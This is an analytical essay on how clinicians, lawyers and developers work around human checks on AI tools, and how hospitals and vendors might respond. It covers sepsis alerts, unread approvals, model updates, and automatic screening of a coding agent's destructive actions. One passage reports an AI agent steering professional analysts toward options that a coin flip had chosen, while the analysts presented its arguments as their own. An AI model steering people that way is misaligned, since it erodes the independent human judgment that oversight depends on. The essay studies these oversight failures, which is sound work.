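The Duke nurses checked the sepsis model's score by reading the patient's electronic record, but the model computes the score from that same record. If somebody has entered another patient's normal blood pressure, both the score and the chart look reassuring, and only someone at the bedside is likely to notice the error. The phone calls wouldn't reveal this weakness in the chart check.

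Suppose a model misses 10% of septic patients, and a nurse's check would miss 20% of those. If the two fail independently, both miss 2% of septic patients. But if half of the model's misses come from wrong data that the nurse also relies on, the nurse misses all of that half and a fifth of the rest:

10% × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 6%

An analyst who assumed that the model's and the nurse's errors were independent would underestimate the number of missed patients by a factor of three, even with accurate figures for the model and for the nurse on ordinary cases.

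Software developers may be creating the same problem. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 39.1% said they check an agent's work with another tool or agent. A second agent could easily repeat the first agent's mistake if it runs on a similar model or reads only the first agent's summary. An automated test is less likely to do so, unless the first agent also wrote the test.

Support for this hazard comes mostly from argument. The best indirect evidence is from Allegheny County, where the check worked. Hotline workers there compensated for many wrong risk scores because they could open the family records themselves, while the tool used a garbled version. If the records themselves had been wrong, the workers would presumably have been misled too.

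### Ignoring a tool for some patients changes what it is tested on

A manufacturer validates a tool on a certain mix of cases. If staff stop using it for some types of case, the mix changes and the published accuracy no longer applies.

Suppose a sepsis tool flags 80% of septic patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The manufacturer tests it on 1,000 patients, 100 of them septic. It produces 80 correct flags and 90 false ones, so 47% are correct. On the ward, nurses recognise the obviously septic patients and treat them without waiting for the tool. Of the next 1,000 patients they use it for, only 30 are septic. The same software now produces 24 correct flags and 97 false ones, so 20% are correct. The real figure would probably be lower still, because the remaining septic patients are harder to recognise.

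Duke did something similar on purpose when it stopped requiring calls about patients already under treatment. That was sensible, but a fall in the share of calls that lead to treatment would then be weak evidence that the model had got worse.

A tool can also look better than it is when staff sometimes choose not to use it. One therapist in the Ontario pilot wrote notes herself when she was flustered, so an audit of her AI drafts would mostly cover her calmer days. If the clinic then made the tool compulsory, its error rate could rise above what the audit found.

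The field studies document selective non-use, such as when the Thai nurses discouraged patients from taking part, but they didn't measure how it changed the tool's accuracy, so that effect is still inferred from observed behaviour. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* describes a related problem, "practice shift", in which staff use a tool on patients it wasn't intended for. This changes the mix by adding cases, and it makes the original validation just as unreliable.

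### Unread approvals become training data

The nurse marked nine unopened alerts as "reviewed", and a supplier might later use the log of those entries to improve the tool, counting "reviewed, no call" as a nurse's opinion that the alert was false. If two of the nine patients were becoming septic, the new version would be trained to ignore patients like them. Overrides can be misread in the same way. If a log records only "protocol not followed", the supplier could count Adam Hart's refusal to give fluids as evidence that the alert was false, though he objected only to the treatment.

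Salerno and colleagues propose Hedwig, a system that adjusts how often a coding agent asks for input based on a developer's past decisions and feedback. They warn that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system that did so could ask less often because the user had stopped reading, which would give the user even fewer chances to object.

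The information that goes into a tool can also be false. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that clinicians have entered dummy data to get past mandatory fields and placed orders under the wrong patient's name. A model trained on those records cannot distinguish an invented patient weight from a measured one.

Even accurate records can give a misleading picture of a tool's performance, because good care can prevent the outcome the tool predicted. Suppose a sepsis tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If staff respond quickly and prevent 20 of those cases, the records will show 20 correct flags instead of 40. If they prevent 30, only 10 flags will appear correct. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* makes the general point that the more a model improves outcomes, the more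 biased the estimates of its performance become. Retraining on such records may then remove useful signals from the model, as *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns. In the example, the retrained model would learn to treat the patients whose sepsis was prevented as if they had never been in danger.

A hospital could get clean data by hiding the tool's output for some randomly chosen patients. But once clinicians rely on the tool, hiding it may put those patients at risk. It is hard to ask a hospital to accept that risk only to evaluate its software.

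There is direct evidence that human errors in labels carry over into models. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. Participants tended to miss the condition they were looking for when it was rare, and the bias persisted when the platform combined several people's labels. Practice images with a more even mix of positive and negative cases reduced the misses. Neural networks trained on labels corrected for the bias were better at detecting rare cases. The labelers were contest participants rather than nurses on a night shift, so it is still an inference that an unread alert leads to a worse sepsis model, though each step is plausible.

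### An update can break a workaround without anyone noticing

Suppose the doctors at an outpatient clinic notice that their AI scribe leaves a blank when it can't make out the name of a drug. They start skimming most notes and reading closely only those with blanks. Then the supplier releases a version that fills in the most likely name. The doctors see fewer blanks and reasonably conclude that the scribe has improved. Their check has stopped working, and the supplier couldn't have tested for this because it didn't know anyone relied on the blanks.

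Workarounds often depend on behaviour that nobody specified, which seems to be less stable than specified behaviour. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of older language models. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements that a prompt hadn't stated, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text. Most updates changed little or improved the results, so the risk from any single update is fairly small, but a hospital may receive several a year.

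Companies can catch such changes if they have tests, but doctors who look for blanks have no tests to show whether that habit still works. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes the search company Tursio, whose instructions to the model passed all of its tests with an older version of GPT-4, 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5. Because the developers saw the failures, they could work on them.

Software can also fail silently when a provider withdraws a model. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied thousands of changes that developers made to public software projects because OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired a model. An estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date. In a sample that two people checked by hand, 8% of the genuine cases involved a silent failure, in which the program hid the error and kept running. For example, one app for identifying dog breeds answered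 "Golden Retriever" every time.

All this evidence is indirect, because it concerns programs, rather than people's habits, that depended on a model. The case report *Operational disruption in healthcare associated with software functionality issue* is closer to what happens on a ward. It describes a security patch to ordinary hospital software that severely disrupted clinical work for several weeks, though it didn't directly harm any patients. The staff noticed that disruption, but a broken workaround is more dangerous when work continues as smoothly as before.

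### Two teams each count on the other's check

A sanctions order from a federal court in California, C.D. Cal. (2025), shows that a check can be missed when work passes from one team to another. Two law firms represented the same client in an insurance dispute. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to the other firm, whose lawyers put the material into the brief. They didn't know AI had been used and didn't ask. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist.

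The special master, a retired judge handling the dispute, found the first two errors by looking up the cases. When he asked about them, the lawyers removed those two and resubmitted the brief with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. He ordered the firms to pay $31,100 and called the affair a "collective debacle". His check worked because he used a legal database instead of relying on the brief. The order doesn't establish what each lawyer assumed about the other firm, but the obvious explanation for so many lawyers leaving the research unchecked is that each firm relied on the other to check it.

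Adding a second reviewer can make things worse. One person who catches 90% of errors misses 10%, so two working independently should miss only 1%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches just 60%, together they miss 16%. An analyst who multiplies the original miss rates will expect the pair to miss a tenth as many errors as one careful reviewer, when they actually miss more.

### Rewriting a hazard-log entry

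A hazard log is the list of hazards and risk controls that a manufacturer or hospital keeps up to date. Suppose a hospital's log for a sepsis tool lists the hazard "false alarm leads to unnecessary treatment" with the control "clinician reviews alert". A more useful entry for the ward where a nurse received 31 alerts in one night might read as follows, with illustrative numbers.

| Part of the entry | Rewritten text |
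|---|---|
| Control | The nurse opens the alert, examines the patient, and records a reason for calling the doctor or not |
| Limits | Covers false alarms only. Patients whom the tool misses need a separate control |
| Conditions | Each nurse gets at most two alerts an hour, can silence the phone without marking an alert as reviewed, and can reach a doctor within 15 minutes |
| Work it needs | About six minutes per alert, plus any calls to the laboratory or the doctor |
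| Sign that it is failing | Alerts exceed two per nurse for two hours in a row, or nurses mark more than 5% of a shift's alerts as reviewed without opening them |
| Who watches | The nurse in charge sees both figures during the shift and can bring in help. The hospital's clinical safety officer looks at the trend every week |
| When to revise the entry | After any change to the software, the staffing or the kind of patients on the ward |

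Examining the patient matters because it gives the nurse information that isn't in the record. Estimating the work means calculating how long the alerts take to review. At six minutes each, 31 alerts take just over three hours. A hospital could make a rough estimate before buying the tool. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the first version of Epic's sepsis model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays in one outside evaluation. At that rate, a hospital with 20,000 stays a year would get alerts in 3,600 of them. Reviewing those would take at least 360 hours, and considerably more if the tool repeats its alerts.

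The nurse that night left nine of the 31 alerts (29%) unopened, far above the 5% limit. But she did so at four in the morning, when the control had already failed. If the alerts came steadily over ten hours, at about three an hour, the first sign would have appeared within two hours of the start.

These signs also come much sooner than evidence about patients. *Validation is not enough* notes that doctors often take days or weeks to settle whether a patient had sepsis, while hospitals routinely have data on how staff acknowledge alerts but rarely analyse that data. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* also recommends tracking alert volume, override rates and response times. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommended monitoring, but that thresholds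 for action were poorly standardised. Each hospital would have to set its own thresholds and adjust them.

Nurses who know about the second sign can get around it by opening an alert and closing it again, so the safety officer should also watch some reviews in person or plant test alerts. Gan and Gan point out that planted tests can reveal a check that has failed silently.

### What could analysts have found beforehand?

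Safety analysts can fairly reply that much of this was foreseeable. Someone could have asked both law firms in a few minutes who would check the citations. A diagram of where the model and the nurse get their information would show that both depend on the same record. Multiplying the expected number of alerts by the minutes each one takes would give an estimate of the workload. A designer who considered foreseeable misuse would exclude from the training data any alerts marked "reviewed" without being opened.

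In these cases, the problem is more how people carry out design-time analysis than the analysis itself. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticizes AI developers for treating good benchmark results as proof of safety, although failures can arise from interactions among parts that each work correctly. Analysts can study many of those interactions at design time.

Involving users helps, but it has limits. Some of Duke's nurses helped develop the sepsis tool, but the chart check still began only after launch. In a workshop before launch, a nurse can describe her present work very well, including unrecorded tasks that the tool might disrupt, but she, like the designers, can only imagine how she will use the new tool.

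Some things therefore can't be known until people have used a tool for some time. Analysts can predict that attention will fade, but not how far or how fast on a particular ward. Nor can they predict which patients staff will stop using the tool for, or what share of approvals staff will give without reading what they approve. They can plan to test every update, but not against habits that staff haven't formed yet. Reliance between teams also takes time to develop, because people usually stop checking a colleague's work only after it has been right for a while.

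## What works better: forbidding a workaround, redesigning the tool or adopting the practice?

If a hospital learns that its nurses are marking alerts as reviewed without opening them, it can forbid the practice, make the nurses pay more attention, change the alerts, adopt what the nurses do instead as a procedure, or withdraw the tool. Redesigning the tool generally has the best support, because it can remove the reason for the workaround. A ban can change behaviour quickly, but it also stops people who had a good reason for the workaround.

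### Forbidding it

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals of a near-total ban on ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The trial used an ordinary drug-ordering system, not AI. Patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together.

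From August 2006, a pop-up blocked such orders for half of the nearly 2,000 clinicians in the trial, while the other half worked as before. Clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia. An order counted as given up if the clinician didn't re-enter it within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 blocks, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the comparison group where a block would have appeared.

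The hospital's ethics board had been so confident in the block that it questioned whether withholding it from half the clinicians was ethical. After six months it stopped the trial, because four patients had missed or waited for a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm, but they made up about one in 13 of the 52 patients affected by the blocks.

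These delays happened even though the block had two ways around it. A clinician with an urgent case had to stop, phone and explain, and some may have put off the call or assumed that a colleague would make it. Without those ways around the block, the delays would probably have been worse. The investigators found the four cases because they looked for them every month. A hospital that installed the block without monthly checks might have seen only the drop in dangerous orders and called it a success.

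The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined. Strom and Schinnar couldn't say whether the benefits outweighed the delays, because nobody had reviewed how many patients on both drugs bled.

A block suits an action that is dangerous, easy to define and rarely necessary, provided that staff have another quick way to proceed and somebody follows up the blocked cases. A ban on scanning copied barcodes would fail this test unless the hospital also gave nurses another way to treat a patient whose chewed wristband won't scan.

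### Making people think first

A milder response is to leave the decision with the operator but add a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes it harder to accept an AI's answer without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these on 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others saw both only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

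When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people in the forcing groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice at once. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the other group. But people with no AI got the same questions right 49% of the time, so forcing restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the questions, forcing made no significant difference. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A researcher told Communications of the ACM that users in routine settings typically abandon systems that demand such effort.

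Later tests have been less encouraging. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who had to answer before seeing the AI's opinion scored 82%, and those who could see it from the start scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with ordinary reference materials, so when the AI is better than the doctor, making the doctor answer first may offer very little protection.

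Six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first departed from the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. None of the other doctors did. The extra step led to a workaround within a one-hour session, while a researcher watched. Excluding those six, answering first took about a minute and a half longer per case.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions instead of delays. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for writing tasks, some of which contained a planted error. People who had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions missed fewer errors than people who had to imagine changing one of its steps, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. In the raw figures, the assumptions group judged the drafts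 most accurately, but it did worse than the group without questions after the analysis adjusted for the tasks and people's traits, so the benefit is doubtful. Participants found the questions about changing a step more helpful, although they were less effective, which is a reason not to choose between such designs by asking users.

Professionals do no better in some of this research. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent. A coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Even on questions where they had already taken a side, the agent's preference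 changed the rate of switching by 53 percentage points. Switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, since both options were reasonable. But 77% of the analysts later justified their choices with the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Operators who are required to write down a reason may therefore give a good one that came from the AI rather than from their own thinking.

Whether people see the AI's output before or after the evidence matters in some settings. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary of product reviews influenced people's ratings more when they saw it before the reviews than after. Reading the image first is still sensible for a radiologist who has time for it, but forming a view first would add work for an overloaded nurse with 31 alerts. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when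 checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This suggests making answers easier to check.

### Changing the alerts

Hospitals can change which alerts appear, who gets them and whether they interrupt. In 2009 Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two American teaching hospitals that used the same list of drug interactions. One ranked its warnings by severity. It blocked the most dangerous orders, asked for a reason before allowing the middle group, and showed the mildest warnings as notes that didn't interrupt. The other interrupted clinicians with every warning. Clinicians accepted 29% of the interrupting warnings at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe warnings, the figures were 100% and 34%, but clinicians at the first hospital had no choice because the system blocked those orders. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways, and higher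 acceptance doesn't necessarily mean fewer injured patients.

Duke sent sepsis alerts to a nurse instead of showing doctors pop-ups that they mostly cancelled. The best experimental evidence for redesign comes from Alibaba's warehouses, where workers departed from packing instructions less often, and packed faster, once the software allowed for the larger boxes they would have taken anyway.

A redesigned alert can have new faults. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot of warnings about newer blood thinners, developed through a user-centred process. Incomplete data still made 16 of 243 alerts false (6.6%), and the team had to fix two other errors in how the alerts worked. In a related trial, *Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing*, prescribers received pharmacists'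 suggestions as messages that didn't interrupt them. A programming error hampered delivery for the last seven months. Prescribers are much less likely to complain about a message that never arrives than about a pop-up, so alerts that don't interrupt need closer monitoring.

### Anthropic's change of default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic screening the default in its coding agent for new sessions on most plans. Software now judges each action, lets routine ones go ahead and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. Anthropic says it made the change because people had stopped reading approval requests. It also wants agents to work longer without interruption.

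Anthropic had good reason to think that manual approval was failing. Besides the high approval rate and the test in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, it found that 62% of users had at some point switched off approvals or told the agent not to ask again about commands. The screening blocked 937 (89.0%) of the test's 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers had stopped only six of the 116 it missed, so keeping manual approval as a second check would have raised the share stopped to just 89.6%, while still interrupting users for approvals.

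Anthropic's data from real use also support screening, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with screening. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The main objection is that people may stop watching altogether. An approval request at least brought a developer back to the screen. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at ten in the evening and found three finished sets of changes in the morning. Nobody approved the agent's actions as it worked. Anthropic published this and other customer stories to promote auto mode, so it evidently sees less watching as a benefit.

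Leaving some agent output unread may also be unavoidable. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Many now build tools to monitor the agents instead. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) connects this to an idea from the 1980s that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

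Part of that new work is unusually hard. If the screening blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. The developer then has to judge the difficult cases after not following the task for hours, which is very close to the problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. He knows when to switch to manual checks, but Vonk (2026) points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. The evidence supports replacing frequent small approvals that people had stopped reading, but it doesn't show that they now check the finished work any better. Anthropic could test that by planting errors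 in the work.

### Adopting the practice or withdrawing the tool

Sometimes a staff workaround supplies something the tool lacks. At Duke, the nurses' own chart review became part of the official workflow. At Nuro, an engineer built his own screening tool, which approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. He shelved it when Anthropic released a similar feature.

Interviews at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) also suggest that adoption can be worthwhile, since the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. However, the interviewees were Anthropic's customers, and they were discussing value, not safety. Nobody has compared Duke's results with and without the chart review, so the case for adopting it also has limits and is based mainly on how the check works.

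An organisation that adopts a practice has to provide time for it. Otherwise, nurses will probably skip the new check and record it as done.

If staff avoid a tool because it adds nothing, removing it may be best. UC Davis Health dropped its chest sensors after the pilot, and Amazon closed its KiroRank leaderboard. The reports of these decisions include no measurements of how the work went afterwards. Low use alone is a poor reason to remove a tool, because a few people may depend on it. A hospital could switch the tool off on two wards for a month and see what staff miss.

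| What staff are doing | Response with the most support | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Something dangerous that is rarely necessary | Block it, with a quick exit and follow-up of blocked cases | One randomised trial, stopped early |
| Accepting AI advice on a few important decisions | Have them judge first, if they have time | Mixed results, mostly from short experiments |
| Approving hundreds of small requests unread | Screen automatically and review the finished work | A large test by the vendor. The effect on later review is unknown |
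| Dismissing alerts that rarely matter | Show fewer, rank them or send them to someone else | Better responses, but little evidence on patients |
| Departing from instructions that don't fit the job | Change the instructions | A randomised experiment in warehouses |
| Adding a useful check | Make it official and staff it | Case studies |
| Avoiding a tool that adds nothing | Withdraw it, after a trial period | Individual decisions |

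### How a report reaches the vendor

A vendor can redesign a tool only if it learns about the problem. Anthropic could see approvals and settings in its own data, so it didn't need developers to report the problem. That works when the workaround happens inside the product. If a nurse presses "reviewed" in a sepsis tool because she can't hear the call bells, the tool's maker can't see her reason.

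Her report would normally go to a manager or into the hospital's incident system, then to a safety officer, and then to the vendor's support desk, which would have to pass it to the people who maintain the hazard log. The report can get lost at any step. The incident form may require her to name a patient who came to harm, and none did. The manager may treat the matter as disobedience and send the nurse for retraining. The support desk may close the case because the button works as designed. The path was much shorter at Duke because the developers and the nurses worked for the same organisation.

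The law mostly requires reports only after something has gone badly wrong. American hospitals must tell the manufacturer when a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, but reporting a malfunction that hurt nobody is voluntary. Once Article 26 of the EU's AI Act applies, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to inform the provider immediately of a serious incident. Neither rule would require a report about a phone that buzzes until somebody presses a button. Staff are even less likely to report problems with unapproved tools, because a doctor who uses ChatGPT on a private phone would have to admit it first.

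Vendors have sometimes made reporting harder through contracts that barred customers from discussing faults in public. US rules under the 21st Century Cures Act now largely prohibit such restrictions for certified health record software. The rules may not cover an AI tool sold separately, so a hospital should check the contract for these restrictions before signing.

People who report problems have some legal protection. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 forbids healthcare providers to punish staff for reporting in good faith to a patient safety organisation, a body that collects such reports confidentially. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. None of these laws fits the nurse's situation well if she only wants to tell her manager that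 the alerts are unworkable and that she has been clearing them unread.

NASA runs a reporting scheme for American aviation that collects reports from pilots and others and removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for violations reported this way, but only if they were inadvertent. Workarounds are deliberate, so a hospital that copied the scheme without changing that condition would not protect the nurse. The hospital would have to promise explicitly that staff can report their own workarounds without punishment, have someone other than their manager receive the reports, and remove their names before anything goes to the vendor.
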